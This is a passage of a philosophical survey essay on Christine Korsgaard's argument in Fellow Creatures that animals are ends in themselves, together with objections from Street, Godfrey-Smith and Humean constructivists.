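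A harder problem, which Korsgaard also raises, is that animals are not very good at maintaining themselves. Natural selection favours bodies that last long enough to reproduce. Hydras and a certain species of jellyfish may die only of accidents, but most animals grow old and die even if nothing happens to them. This may help the species adapt, by providing a steady supply of slightly different individuals. If so, decline is as much a part of how a rabbit works as growth is, and it is unclear why we should call the rabbit self-maintaining. Perhaps only the species maintains itself, and species die out too. Biologists assign functions to hearts and kidneys, but this does not solve the problem, because Korsgaard needs the whole animal to have a function.

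She replies that functions exist from a point of view. Cutting is the function of a knife from the point of view of someone with something to cut. Water is good for me from the point of view of a thirsty creature disposed to seek water out and enjoy it. I may be just as disposed to grow old, but I do not seek out ageing or enjoy it. Ageing is therefore not part of my final good, and she concludes that it is not part of my functional good either.

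This seems to reverse the theory's order of explanation. Final good was supposed to be functional good that an animal has started to pursue, but now the animal's pursuits determine what counts as functional good. Korsgaard also can't say that whatever appeals to an animal is good for it, because animals are often drawn to things that are bad for them. Humans, for example, evolved to crave salt and fat so that we would stock up for lean times, and these cravings harm us when the lean times never come.

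She tries to avoid this problem by appealing to the self. On her view, animals became conscious subjects with a more or less unified point of view when they began to act on what they perceived. Since then, "good for me" has meant good for that subject, and my functional good is whatever supports my having a self. A diet of salt and fat is therefore bad for me, and so is ageing, however useful it is to my species.

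Korsgaard thinks having a self requires only minimal self-awareness, so even a rabbit can have one. She thinks pain is a form of self-consciousness, because the animal feels what the world is doing to it, and that a tiger who stays downwind of her prey must have some sense of where she herself is. Selves also come in degrees. Frequent beatings make an animal fearful or aggressive, whether or not it remembers any particular one, so its past shapes how it experiences the present. The more an animal's past shapes its experience, the more sense it makes to speak of its good or bad *life* and not just its good or bad moments. An animal whose experiences were largely disconnected might lose less by dying, though Korsgaard says she is ambivalent about this conclusion.

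One drawback of appealing to the self is that how a species lives no longer settles what is good for its members. A Pacific salmon that swims upriver, spawns and dies is doing what salmon do, and doing it eagerly. By Aristotle's standard it functions perfectly, but by the standard of what supports the salmon's self, the journey is a disaster. Plants are also a problem. They have no point of view, so rain can be good for them only from someone else's, although the 2025 manuscript dates the good from the beginning of life. But Korsgaard's argument about valuing ourselves probably doesn't have to cover plants, because it needs only creatures that experience their own condition as good or bad and act accordingly.

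### Well-functioning or experience?

A hedonist would drop functions and say that a rabbit has a good simply because it can feel pleasure and pain. Korsgaard agrees with hedonists that a creature's good must be something it can experience as good. But she objects that they tend to locate the value in the experience itself, as if it did not matter whose experience it was. On her view, pleasure is the way an animal *perceives* its good. Pleasure is also part of that good, but only when it is pleasure in the right things. We should not even want to be without some pains, such as grief for someone we loved.

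It is not clear whether she regards functioning or experience as basic. In one version of her handout, an animal's good is an activity, "to function well consciously", while in another it is an awareness of that activity, "to be conscious of functioning well". Usually this makes no difference because, as she points out in both versions, an animal that did not enjoy being in good condition would not survive.

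How a creature feels does not always match how well it is functioning. A rabbit with a painless tumour feels fine, but things are already going badly for it, and Korsgaard can explain this better than a hedonist who looks only at how the rabbit feels now. Phantom pain is harder for her to explain. A man who has lost a leg may feel pain in the missing foot. She could say that his misperception of his own condition is itself a failure to function well. But the pain is bad for him mainly because it hurts. An equally false but painless impression that his foot was still there would trouble him much less. So experience seems to matter in its own right, and not only as a sign of how well the body is working.

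For a hedonist, the god who needs nothing and still enjoys itself plainly has a good. In Korsgaard's theory, however, pleasure helps a vulnerable creature keep track of how it is doing, and a god that cannot come to harm has nothing to keep track of. She could reply that the god functions perfectly and enjoys doing so. But for plants and rabbits, functioning meant maintaining themselves, and for the god it would have to mean something else.

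### Happy worlds and miserable ones

Tethered value has a consequence that many philosophers find hard to accept. Most people would call a happy world better than a miserable one. If both worlds have the same inhabitants, the happy world is better for them. But suppose the inhabitants are entirely different. Korsgaard imagines one world whose population suits its resources, so that everyone has enough and people tend to respect each other. In the other, which she calls the Recognizable World, the population has outgrown the resources, and people are poor, suspicious and hostile to each other. No individual lives in both worlds, so the first is not better for anyone. It seems she must either give up tethering or deny that the first world is better.

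She answers that when an agent asks which world is "better", the question is which end to choose, and so which world we would create if we could. A creator who is going to make sentient beings has a duty to make as good a world as possible for them, whoever they turn out to be. The happy world is therefore better for someone after all, "whoever gets created". If we merely contemplate the two worlds and ask which is better, she says, we cannot compare them. And annihilating the miserable world to replace it with the happy one would be better for nobody and worse for many of those who died early as a result.

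Korsgaard treats the related "non-identity problem" in the same way. If we use less electricity by going to bed at sunset, couples will conceive at different times, and different people will be born. Some philosophers infer that such measures cannot benefit future people, because the people who would have suffered from climate change will never exist. Korsgaard finds it perverse to assume that we have duties only to particular individuals and never to whoever will stand in a certain relation to us. Parents can have duties to their future children, whoever they might be, and we can have duties to the future inhabitants of the planet.

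This is a sensible account of duties, but less convincing as an account of what is better for someone. "Whoever gets created" refers to different people in the happy world and the miserable one. If voters elect a rich mayor instead of a poor one, the mayor will be richer, but nobody will have gained any money. Korsgaard partly concedes the point when she says that the happy world is better because it is more worthy of choice, and not the other way round. Her account then rests mostly on the creator's duty, and Korsgaard can keep the common judgement about the two worlds only as a judgement about what an agent ought to do.

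Korsgaard objects to adding up the goods of different people. Suppose that Adam and Bella each have six units of happiness, and that moving some chocolate from Adam to Bella would leave him with five and her with nine. The total rises from twelve to fourteen, but no one enjoys that total. The change is better for Bella and worse for Adam, and Korsgaard thinks there is no further sense in which it is better or worse. She does allow comparisons of size. We should save one person's life rather than give chocolates to thousands, because the person in danger has a greater claim on us than any one of the others. But she agrees with the philosopher John Taurek, who denied that the numbers give us a reason to save five strangers rather than one and suggested tossing a coin.

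Korsgaard says that we cannot add up goods because goodness is a relation and not a property, but that cannot be the whole reason. A debt is also a relation, since every debt is owed to somebody, yet a firm can add up what it owes to different creditors even though it owes no single creditor the total. Her further claim that nothing can be better unless it is better for someone is what rules out the sum, and a utilitarian rejects that claim.

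Many people think that a world with no inhabitants would be better than one with only miserable inhabitants, and Korsgaard mentions this among the judgements that cause trouble for her. But the duty she describes falls on a creator who is already going to create someone, so it doesn't settle this comparison, or whether a creator who could make only miserable creatures ought to make none.

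## Two ways of being an end in itself, and the case for animals

On Korsgaard's theory, the fact that grass is good for rabbits gives nobody a reason to act until some agent decides that a rabbit's good is worth promoting. To show that rabbits have a claim on us, she therefore has to find a decision we have already made that covers them. She thinks we make one whenever we act for our own good.

### The vegetable garden

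Chapter 8 of Korsgaard's *Fellow Creatures* (2018) gives the example of someone who wants to grow vegetables and takes this as a reason to value having a garden. Before she decides, the only thing in the garden's favour is that it would be good for her. If she goes ahead, she treats what is good for her as absolutely good, meaning good from everyone's point of view. If asked why, she can say only that she is a creature for whom things can be good or bad.

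Korsgaard explains in *Interacting with Animals* (2011) that a woman who wants a garden is claiming that everyone must regard it as a good thing for *her* to get what is good for her. She isn't claiming that everyone should want a garden. Her claim also holds only within the limits of what is morally permissible, so she may not plant her beans on somebody else's land.

Once she has decided, her choice is in effect a small law that binds her and her neighbours. She has to plant out the seedlings even when she would rather stay indoors. Her neighbours have to keep off the beds, and one of them should perhaps lend her a spade if she needs it.

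Korsgaard describes these as two "moments" in the act of choice. The thought that her good matters leads the gardener to choose the garden in the first place. The thought that she can make laws concerns what her choice then requires of her and of others. She regards herself as an end in itself both times, but in different senses, which Korsgaard, in *Précis of fellow creatures*, calls passive and active. In the passive sense, an end in itself is a creature whose good we must treat as absolutely good. In the active sense, it is someone with the standing to make claims on herself and others through her choices. (A rabbit is an end in itself only in the passive sense, however busily it forages.)

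Korsgaard no longer thinks the active sense is enough, although the original regress argument relied on nothing else. *The place of animals in Kantian ethics* (Birch, 2019) explains why. If our ends become good only when we choose them, then they are all equally worthless beforehand, and we have no basis for choosing. Suppose the gardener has a bad back and wonders whether the vegetables are worth the pain. She can't settle this by respecting her own choice, as Korsgaard points out about such cases, because she hasn't made one yet. She has to treat the pain as bad and ask whether it is bad enough to put her off.

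### Laws that protect those who did not make them

Kant did not separate the two senses. In an essay on the beginnings of human history, he retells the story of Eden as an account of how reason developed. Human beings first learn to try foods they are not drawn to by instinct, then to restrain their sexual impulses, and then to think about the future, including their deaths. In the last step, a man tells a sheep that nature gave it its pelt for his use and not for its own. At the same moment, he realises that he may not address other human beings in this way, because they are ends in themselves like him. In Kant's account, then, we discovered human equality when we stopped regarding the other animals as fellow creatures. Korsgaard took the title of her 2004 lecture from this passage.

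In that lecture she argued that Kant had conflated two ideas of an end in itself. One is a source of claims that every rational agent must recognise. The other is someone who can give those claims the force of law by helping to make the laws. Kant thought that all value comes from lawmaking, and inferred that only lawmakers can be ends in themselves. Korsgaard accepts that we can have duties to animals only through laws that we ourselves make, but denies that his conclusion follows, because a law can protect someone who had no part in making it.

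For example, Kant's political philosophy includes a class of "passive citizens", including women, children, apprentices and house servants, who could not vote but whose rights the state protected. We no longer accept that women or servants belong in such a class, but the idea makes sense. Suppose only men can vote, and they pass a law guaranteeing everyone free speech. If a man then tries to silence a woman, she has a claim against him under a law whose authority he accepts, although she could not vote for it.

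A sheep, unlike the woman, cannot appeal to the law, and this suggests a better argument for Kant's position. Having a duty is different from owing it to someone. I may have a duty not to deface a painting, but I don't owe this to the painting. Suppose a Christian and a Muslim each believe that their own scripture commands kindness to everyone. Each has a duty to be kind to the other, but neither can sincerely demand the other's kindness as a right, because they would have to appeal to a scripture whose authority they reject. People seem to owe things to each other only under laws they share. Kant would add that they must make these laws together, which animals cannot do.

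Korsgaard replies that "owing" has another legitimate sense, which she takes from the philosopher Joel Feinberg. In this sense, we owe a duty to those whose interests the law is meant to protect. A country's law against murder protects foreigners on its soil, so its citizens owe it to those foreigners, and not just to one another, not to kill them. She concedes that we owe duties to animals in a slightly different sense from the one in which we owe them to people, because animals do not make claims on us in the name of shared laws and we instead make claims on ourselves on their behalf.

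This reply shows only that moral laws *could* protect animals. A parliament can protect an interest because its members already think it morally important. On Korsgaard's view, moral laws cannot arise this way, because they determine which interests are morally important. She therefore cannot say that we must make laws for animals because their suffering matters.

Kant's test of universal law does not help establish a duty to animals either. It works well against lying promises, because promising depends on a convention. But hunting, eating and experimenting on animals depend only on the laws of nature, and they work just as well if everybody does them. The same is true of stabbing people, so this is a fault in the test and does not justify hunting. In her 2004 lecture, Korsgaard imagined a vivisectionist who calls a former pet to the laboratory table by promising it a treat. Lenders would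 eventually stop believing false promises, but animals would probably keep falling for this trick however many people used it. So she looked for the duty to animals in the argument for the Formula of Humanity, by asking what we value about ourselves.

### What we value when we value ourselves

Only a citizen with a vote can help pass a law against murder, but his reason for supporting it need not be just that it is bad when *voters* die. In the same way, the lecture suggests, we demand that nobody torture, hunt or eat us partly because these acts assault our animal nature. Our autonomy, or power to make laws for ourselves, lets us make the demand, but it is not the whole reason for it.

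Korsgaard immediately qualified this. If we say that we forbid torture *because* it is bad for us as animals, we imply that reasons existed before anyone valued anything, which a constructivist denies. But when we decide to treat our own good as mattering, we have in mind our good as living creatures, so we value our animal nature as well as our autonomy.

Kant came close to this idea when he discussed a human being's duties to himself "as an animal being". If I can owe something to myself as an animal, can I also owe it to another animal? Kant's list of these duties includes not killing or maiming oneself and not stupefying oneself with food and drink, but he always grounds them in the claim that we must not use our animal capacities in ways that do not befit our moral nature. Korsgaard comments that he seems to treat our animal being as little more than a place to house morality.

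In 2011 Korsgaard distinguished a weaker and a stronger version of the argument. The weaker version rests on particular interests. You would make it a law that nobody may cause you to suffer merely for their own purposes, partly because you think it is up to you to decide what is worth suffering for, but also because you object to suffering. You object to it simply as a sentient being, and the other animals share the interest behind that objection.

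The stronger version concerns the self that has the interests. When I treat what is good for me as absolutely good, my rational self, which chooses and makes laws, confers value on the self for whom things can go well or badly. Korsgaard writes of the self that receives the value, "It is also, or rather it is, your animal self." Since the law I make is universal, it confers value on animal nature wherever it is found, so all animals are ends in themselves.

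The two versions do not cover the same interests. According to the animal scientist Temple Grandin, whom Korsgaard cites, pigs love nothing more than rooting around in straw. Few people share this interest, so the weaker version protects it only if we describe it more generally, perhaps as an interest in using one's natural faculties. The stronger version protects it directly, because rooting in straw is good for the pig. The same holds for interests that only human beings have, such as wanting to do philosophy. In 2004 Korsgaard argued that even when we value these interests, we value the kind of good that belongs to creatures who experience and pursue their own good.

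The stronger version, which depends on the words "or rather", also needs more defence. If the self that receives value were *also* my animal self, my rational self might receive some value too, and someone could claim that only the combination counts. Korsgaard thinks having a good is enough to count, but critics dispute whether we value our good as animals or as rational beings.

### The argument in steps

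The version in *Fellow Creatures* combines these pieces. Steps 1 to 4 below concern a human being choosing something for herself, and steps 5 to 8 extend the result to the other animals.

1. A rational being can pursue an end only if she takes it to be absolutely good.
2. She has no insight into values that exist independently of anyone. All she has to go on is that some things are good or bad for her.
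3. So when she pursues the garden, she takes something to be absolutely good simply because it is good for her.
4. To treat what is good for a creature as absolutely good, just because it is good for that creature, is to treat the creature as an end in itself in the passive sense. She therefore treats herself as such an end.
5. The only fact about herself that she relied on in step 3 is that she has a final good.
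6. The other animals have a final good too.
7. If a fact about her is a sufficient reason for treating her good in this way, the same fact about another creature is a sufficient reason for treating that creature's good in the same way.
8. She is therefore committed to treating the other animals as ends in themselves in the passive sense.

Step 8 shows only what the gardener is committed to. Korsgaard concludes that animals *are* ends in themselves, and for this she relies on constructivism. She says in her 2004 lecture that animal nature is an end in itself "because our own legislation makes it so". She later added, in a note to the 2011 paper, that the argument would also work for a realist, who could say that we *recognise* the value of a creature's good instead of conferring it. But she admitted that this recognition would have to be a kind of intuition, and a philosopher can always insist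 that he intuits value only in rational beings. The constructivist version is harder to resist in this way because it starts from something the opponent himself does whenever he pursues what is good for him.

Critics have attacked the step from pursuing one's own ends to valuing oneself, and the idea that one person's good can become good from everyone's point of view. Sebo (2019) is somewhat sceptical that anyone who values anything must value herself and others as ends. But he thinks Korsgaard makes a good case that those who accept this claim for human beings should accept it for animals too. He adds that most of us may commit ourselves to valuing people and animals for roughly her reasons, even if reason alone does not force us to. In that case the argument would still apply to most people, but it could not persuade someone who never took his own good to matter.

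#### Who can claim the passive status, and who has it

A rabbit cannot go through these steps, because it never asks whether wanting the grass is a good reason to eat it. Human beings have to ask, and anyone who concludes that her own good is worth pursuing claims to be an end in itself in the passive sense. Only rational beings can make this claim, and they have to make it to pursue their own good.

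It doesn't follow that only rational beings have the status they claim. To make a valid will, a person must be able to understand what she is doing, but she can leave her house to a newborn baby. Similarly, making the claim takes reason, but the claim is about having a good. Korsgaard observes that in looking after ourselves and those we love, we are "doing rationally what every animal does naturally". She thinks it would be odd to read the gardener's choice as a declaration that the natural interests of *rational* beings are good.

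Valuing our own rationality also does not commit us to looking down on creatures without it. A man may care a great deal about being a good father without thinking less of men who have no children. He would think badly of himself if he neglected his children, because he holds himself to the standards of a role that childless men do not have. Korsgaard thinks we should value our moral nature in the same way, by trying to live up to it.

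Her argument differs from the more familiar argument from marginal cases. Defenders of that argument argue that infants and some adults cannot reason either, so if we have duties to them, a lack of reason cannot rule out duties to animals. Korsgaard rejects this. On her view, an infant is a rational being at an early stage of life, and an adult who has lost the use of reason lacks something human beings need in order to function, whereas a rabbit functions well without it. Sebo replies that human beings who cannot reason may have their own form of life, in which they can do well with the right support. He also notes that belonging to a rational species does not enable anyone to take part in making laws. The dispute bears on whether these people are ends in themselves in the active sense, but they all are in the passive sense, because things can go well or badly for them.

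#### What the status requires

Treating people as ends largely means acting in ways they could agree to, but animals cannot give informed consent. Someone who catches a stray cat in a baited cage, even for the cat's own good, both tricks and forces it. Korsgaard thinks we may still deal with animals in ways to which they would plausibly consent if they could. Such dealings must be fair, benefit both sides, and let the animal live something like its own kind of life. Under good conditions, this standard might allow us to keep pets and working dogs, and perhaps even to take wool, milk and eggs. It rules out killing animals for food and torturing them for scientific information. To apply it, we have to judge what is good for the animal, since there is no actual choice for us to respect.

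In 2004 Korsgaard was unsure how far the argument extended. A drooping plant seems to give us a reason to water it, and people wince when someone breaks a good tool. At the risk of "being thought a complete lunatic", she admitted she was tempted to extend some moral standing to plants and even to machines, perhaps in lesser degrees or different kinds. The later version of the argument excludes plants and machines because it appeals to final goods, which only conscious creatures have.

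### What lawmakers may value

Korsgaard thinks that having a good grounds the passive status and that no further ground is needed. In *The philosophical necessity of animal rights*, written for general readers, she says that our reason for treating an animal's good as absolutely good "is simply that it is somebody's good". A being for which nothing could go well or badly could not have this status, since it would have no good for anyone to respect.

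Korsgaard does not say the same of the active status. In *Valuing Our Humanity*, she says that a lawmaker's standing gives a person the right to confer value on "anything whatever", and that the person need not use this right to satisfy her own natural desires and needs. Korsgaard says Kant took it for granted that we do choose to satisfy them when morality permits. So the gardener would be within her rights as a lawmaker if she left her plot to the bees. This description of the active status does not require a lawmaker to have natural interests.

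Some of Korsgaard's other remarks seem to tie lawmaking more closely to having a good. In 2011 she wrote that rational beings need reasons, that we find them in what is naturally good for us, and that we therefore "almost inevitably" treat our natural good as absolutely good. Since she says "almost", she seems to be describing what creatures like us do rather than what every rational being must do. In her 2004 lecture she goes further, saying that if no beings mattered to themselves, there would be no such thing as value. But it does not follow that every being that values something must matter to itself. An agent with no good of its own, living among gardeners and rabbits, could still find many things that were good for them.

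The phrase "anything whatever" is also hard to reconcile with tethered value, the view that whatever is good or important must be good for someone or important to someone. Suppose a lawmaker votes for a garden on a planet that no creature will ever visit. The garden would be good for nobody, so on Korsgaard's view it seems no vote could make it good. She could reply that the garden is important *to* the lawmaker who votes for it. If the lawmaker has no good of its own, this reply works only if things can be important to an agent for which nothing can go well or badly.

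## From valuing one's own ends to valuing oneself and others

Critics do not accept two of the gardener's inferences. The first is from valuing a garden to valuing herself, and the second is from "this would be good for me" to "this is good from everyone's point of view". Both come before the argument turns to animals, so if either fails, it weakens the case for respecting other people as much as the case for respecting animals.

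### A worker who lives for her queen

In "Coming to Terms with Contingency" (2012), Sharon Street attacks the first inference. She asks us to imagine a highly intelligent, ant-like alien who is a worker in a colony ruled by a queen. The creature reflects on what she does and has consistent values. Like animals on earth, she feels the condition of her own body, and many things are important to her. But the only things she values for their own sake are the well-being and survival of the queen and the colony. She thinks her own life and health are of trivial importance and values them only as means.

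She eats and rests so that she can keep carrying food. If she learned that the colony would do slightly better without her, she would see nothing to weigh against that. She would not think of her death as a sacrifice, since we can only sacrifice what we think is worth keeping.

Street concludes that an agent can value things without valuing herself as an end. For a constructivist, the queen's welfare has value only in the sense that some agent values it, which implies nothing about the value of that agent. The worker does have a good of her own, since starvation would be bad for her, but she does not think that good is worth pursuing for its own sake.

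Korsgaard might reply that no animal could be like this, since in *Fellow Creatures* she makes acting for one's own functional good part of being an animal. Hunger presumably does make food look attractive to the worker. But on Korsgaard's account, a reflective being can step back from her hunger and ask whether it gives her a reason to eat. The worker has asked this and decided that her hunger gives her a reason only because the colony needs her. Korsgaard also allows that an animal's instincts may extend beyond its own good to its offspring and sometimes to its group. It is hard to see why a species with strong instincts of this kind could not learn to reflect.

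If "trivial" means that the worker's good counts for its own sake but only very slightly, Korsgaard has all she needs, because her argument does not require anyone's good to count for much. The worker is a counterexample only if her good counts for nothing apart from its usefulness. Suppose she has a headache one evening that will be gone by morning and will not affect her work, and a leaf that would cure it is within reach. Most of us would take the leaf, but the worker Street needs would see no point in taking it. Her attitude is strange, but it does not contradict anything else she believes.

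### Does the worker value herself after all?

Korsgaard's later account of valuing suggests another reply. On that account, we show that we value ourselves whenever we let what is important to us determine our ends. The queen is important to the worker, and the worker lets this determine everything she does. In this thin sense the worker values herself, even though she thinks she is expendable.

But the account also requires her to confer value on her interests just because they are hers, and she probably does not. Suppose she learns that a parasite will infect her tonight, and that from tomorrow she will care only about piling up pebbles. If her concerns mattered to her just because they were hers, she would have some reason to collect pebbles for the morning. Surely she would ask the other workers to lock her up instead. She works for the queen's sake. Similarly, a human father would refuse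 a pill that would make him as devoted to stamps as he now is to his children, since he does not think that his children matter only because he cares about them.

As a constructivist, Korsgaard would ask the worker why the queen's welfare is worth pursuing, given that nothing is good independently of anyone. The worker can answer that it is good for the queen, which is consistent with tethered value. Korsgaard allows this answer in her article for general readers, where she describes the decision behind a choice as treating something as absolutely good because it is good for me "or for someone I care about". So the worker can treat the queen as an end in itself in the passive sense without treating herself as one.

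This would help Korsgaard only if the worker serves the queen because the queen is a creature with a good. The worker could then start with the queen's good and extend the result to every creature that has a good, including the other workers and finally herself, just as the gardener starts with her own good and extends the result to other creatures. But Street's worker would more likely say that she serves the queen because this is *her* queen, and she may have no interest in the queen of the next colony. In that case she resembles an egoist who says that his good matters because it is his, except that the good she cares about is the queen's.

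Perhaps she values herself as a lawmaker, in the active sense. She keeps working when she is tired, and she expects the other workers to clear the tunnel for her. But an ambulance driver also expects cars to pull over, and he can do so without thinking he is important, because his claim comes from the patient. Korsgaard could answer that somebody had to decide that the patient matters, and that the worker likewise relies on her own judgement that the queen matters. If relying on one's own judgement is enough for valuing oneself, then every agent values herself and there can be no counterexample. But a being who values herself only as the one who decides has not yet decided that her own or anyone else's hunger matters.

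Some Kantians, following the American philosopher Alan Gewirth, start from the means that every agent needs. We have to be alive to do anything, so each of us has a reason to want to be alive, whatever our other aims. Even someone planning suicide has to live long enough to carry it out. The worker can accept this argument, but it gives her a reason to look after herself only as she would a good tool, and she loses that reason as soon as her death would serve the colony better.

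Street thinks her example points to a general fault in Korsgaard's method. The claim that an agent "must" value herself could state a truth about reasons that holds whatever anyone values, but then it is a realist claim. Or it could be true by definition, in the way that a parent must have a child, but that gives nobody a reason to have children. Street also thinks we can ask what we have reason to value only in light of other things we already value. Without them, the question is like asking whether the Empire State Building is taller without saying than what.

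Korsgaard can fairly reject this choice. Someone who intends to spend the weekend at the coast but refuses every means of getting there is going wrong by her own standards. We don't need an independent fact about reasons to see this, and Street accepts that agents can make such mistakes. So commitments can arise from within an agent's own point of view. But Korsgaard still has to show that valuing oneself is one of them, and the example of the worker suggests that it isn't. Human beings, unlike the worker, generally mind their headaches. Korsgaard could therefore restrict her first inference to agents who already care about their own good for its own sake, but she would then have to give up the claim that it holds for every agent who values anything.

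### Shoes like mine

The second inference matters even for someone who cares a great deal about her own good. Korsgaard does not say that this inference is a matter of logic. She grants that something can be good for a particular person without being good absolutely or giving anyone else a reason to promote it, but she claims that we *take* what is good for us to be absolutely good when we choose it. The philosopher Andrew Chignell, who reviewed *Fellow Creatures* in 2020, calls this a bootstrapping move, because treating what is good for us as absolutely good is supposed to make it so.

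Godfrey-Smith (2021), in *Further Thoughts on Fellow Creatures*, argues that choosing does not commit us to nearly so much. If I decide to do something and think I have good reason to, I will think that other people could see the sense in it, and could see that they would want to do something similar in a situation like mine. (He says "like mine" because it should not matter who is in the situation.) So in one way everybody can see the goodness of what I am after. But other people may be in quite different situations, and nothing so far gives them a reason to put any value of their own on my getting it.

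Godfrey-Smith concludes that "good from everyone's point of view" has two senses. It can mean that everyone can recognise a thing as good for anybody in a certain situation, or that the thing is part of a shared good, which everyone has reason to pursue. Korsgaard moves from the first sense to the second when she says that an absolute good is good from everyone's point of view, and then adds, as if she were only rephrasing, that we can include it in a common good that we all pursue together. Godfrey-Smith accepts that rational action might presuppose goodness in the first sense, but sees no reason to think it presupposes goodness in the second.

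Kant illustrates the gap with a joke in which King Francis I declares that he wants just what his brother Charles wants, which is Milan. Each king fully understands why the other would want the city, but that does not make it a good they can pursue together.

Korsgaard compares reasons for action with reasons for belief, which she says must be the same for everyone. The same evidence about a crime cannot support a suspect's guilt for you and his innocence for me. Godfrey-Smith agrees that the two cases are alike, but says this helps his side. He argues that I can see that I would believe what you do if I had your evidence, yet have no inclination to believe it because my evidence is different.

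This reply is less convincing than the rest of his argument. Once you tell me what you saw, it becomes evidence for me too, and I have to take it into account. If needs worked the same way, learning that you are hungry would give me a reason to feed you, which is roughly what Korsgaard believes. But they may not. I can ignore what you saw only by reasoning badly about the crime, while it is not clear that ignoring your hunger involves any mistake in reasoning.

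### The bicycle and the wine

Godfrey-Smith tests the inference on two people who each want something the other has left poorly guarded. Suppose Nora leaves a bicycle unlocked by her front door, and her neighbour Tom keeps a case of wine in an open garage. Nora would like the wine and Tom would like the bicycle. Each knows what the other wants, and each can see that it would make sense for anyone in their position to take what they wanted.

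Nora buys a lock for the bicycle. She doesn't conclude that she has a reason to leave it out for Tom, but plans around his wishes as she would plan around a forecast of rain. She also doesn't think that Tom ought to let her have the wine, so she isn't claiming anything for herself that she denies to him. Both of them are reasoning well, and each can see that the other is, but neither cares about the other's interests.

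Some passages in Korsgaard seem to exclude such behaviour. She says that we can count what is good for one person among the absolute goods as long as it is not bad for anyone, and losing the wine would be bad for Tom. She also says that each person's right to confer absolute value on her ends is limited by everyone else's right to do the same. Godfrey-Smith considers two readings of this limit. It could be an extra restriction, added because the claim would otherwise entitle us to trample over each other. More probably, Korsgaard means it to be part of the argument from the start. If I think my being rational is enough to give value to what I seek, I have to think the same about you.

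In his view, the second reading has the same problem. Korsgaard requires that a person's principle be acceptable from any rational being's point of view. As Nora carries off the wine, she can say that her principle is acceptable to Tom, in the sense that he can see its point and is thinking along the same lines. If "acceptable" instead means that Tom could agree to her taking the wine, she fails the test, but this would trouble her only if she already cared about his agreement.

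A Kantian might object that if everyone took unguarded goods, people would stop leaving them unguarded and the method would no longer work. Kant reasons this way about lying promises, and the reasoning seems to fit theft. It shows that Nora cannot will her principle as a law for everyone. But she never proposed it as one, and Korsgaard has to show that she did so just by choosing. Godfrey-Smith also wonders how much detail such a principle may contain. Nora might propose that everyone should take unguarded wine when they have a new lock on their bicycle and a neighbour who is away until Sunday, a law that would leave most garages unaffected.

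### What we claim when we choose

Korsgaard's best answer is that Nora is unusual. Most of us expect others to keep out of our way and sometimes to help, and Korsgaard takes this as a sign that we think it absolutely good that we get what is good for us.

"Expect" can mean "predict" or "demand", and Korsgaard needs it to mean "demand". In the magazine essay that his notes accompany, Godfrey-Smith wrote that he only hopes for non-interference, is pleased when he gets it, and is glad to live in a society that discourages interference. A defender of Korsgaard could reply that he may not have noticed everything his choices imply, just as a person can accept the axioms of arithmetic without seeing what follows from them.

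Chignell gives the example of someone who wants to walk into a restaurant and thinks this gives him a claim against anyone who would block his way. He will be annoyed if snow has drifted against the door, but if a stranger stands in the doorway and refuses to move, he will object, and in objecting he assumes that the stranger has a reason to move. Someone who had only hopes about other people would react to the stranger as he does to the snow. Very few of us react this way, which is evidence for Korsgaard, and slightly better evidence than reports about what we expect.

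But it may not show that the man takes his *good* to matter from the stranger's point of view. Suppose that he has gout and the restaurant serves only steak. The meal will be bad for him, but the stranger still should not block the door. So the man's claim does not depend on the meal's being good for him. It seems to depend on his right to go where he chooses, which belongs to his standing as a lawmaker.

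Requests for help are better evidence. A woman who has fallen through the ice and shouts to people on the bank wants them to act because of what will happen to her if they don't, not out of respect for her choices. If she thinks it would be wrong of them to walk on, she thinks her own good gives them a reason to help, which is very close to what Korsgaard wants to show. I suspect most people in her position would think this. Nora might not. She might offer the bystanders money, or hope they are kinder than she is, and admit that she would have walked on herself. This would make her cold, but it is hard to see any confusion in her thinking.

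Korsgaard acknowledges in a note that she is also assuming here that reasons are public, meaning that their force extends to all rational beings, and says she has defended this elsewhere. She adds that she is writing mainly for people who already grant that human beings have legitimate claims on each other and are unsure only about animals. Such readers accept the second inference in the human case. They still need to know whether the claims they accept rest on something that animals also have.

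Her earlier defence of public reasons, in *The Sources of Normativity*, draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument that there could not be a language that only one person could understand. She argued that there likewise could not be a reason with force for only one person. The comparison does not obviously resolve the problem raised by Godfrey-Smith's distinction. If it works, it shows that other people must be able to understand my reasons, as Tom understands Nora's. She also needs to show that my reasons should carry weight with them.

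Godfrey-Smith allows that the argument could go further with additional premises, such as a philosophical rejection of certain kinds of self-interest. Another would be that what we value in ourselves is a feature we share with others, so we must extend our concern to everyone who has it. He doubts that ordinary choices presuppose anything like this. He agrees with Korsgaard, however, that we should change much of what we do in farming and experimentation, and thinks we can get there by a "less compulsory" path.

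### The Humean alternative

*Qu'est-ce qu'un constructiviste peut dire sur la question animale* ("What can a constructivist say about the animal question") applies Street's criticisms of Korsgaard's earlier work to *Fellow Creatures*. The article accepts tethered value but holds that Korsgaard does not stick to it. She says that a creature's pursuit of its own good creates obligations for every moral agent. The article applies her own question, "important to whom?", to this claim. According to the article, only agents who already have certain values will think that the creature's pursuit creates obligations for them, and to say otherwise is to adopt a point of view from nowhere.

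This charge is too quick. Korsgaard's claim is about what every agent is committed to from the agent's own point of view, not about what holds from no point of view at all. If she were right that nobody can choose anything without valuing herself and others, she could answer "for whom?" with "for anyone who chooses". Refuting her requires an agent who chooses without these commitments, so Street's worker and Nora are stronger objections than the general complaint.

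The article also objects that even if we could not help valuing our own functioning, this value would not necessarily outrank our other ends. This is correct, but it counts only against a stronger view than Korsgaard needs. She says that one person's genuine reason gives everyone else a reason too, though not necessarily an overriding one.

On the Humean view, what an agent has reason to do depends on her own values and the facts, but others can still argue with her about it. Suppose a man hates all suffering but has always assumed that fish feel nothing. If he finds good evidence that they suffer, his own values give him a reason to care how people catch them, and it would be inconsistent to ignore it. The article mentions other ways to persuade people. We can cite research on animal behaviour that undermines old assumptions about animals, or revive a neglected principle, such as the idea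 that animals have inherent worth. If these fail, we can appeal to shared interests, since someone indifferent to animals may still want to protect biodiversity. The author is optimistic about these methods, partly because groups of people have in the past recognised how much they had in common with others and changed their view of what they owed them.

An argument of this kind can follow Korsgaard's steps. A woman who thinks her pain matters just because it hurts, and who demands that others take it seriously, has reason to take an animal's pain seriously as well. A Humean will say that her conclusion follows from her values, and that someone with different values might not be able to draw it.

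### The coherent Caligula

The standard objection to this Humean view uses Street's example of a Caligula whose values are perfectly consistent and who has made no factual mistakes. Humeans have to say that he has good reason to torture people. Critics conclude, in words borrowed from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, that the view leaves us with no moral objection to torturing a child for fun.

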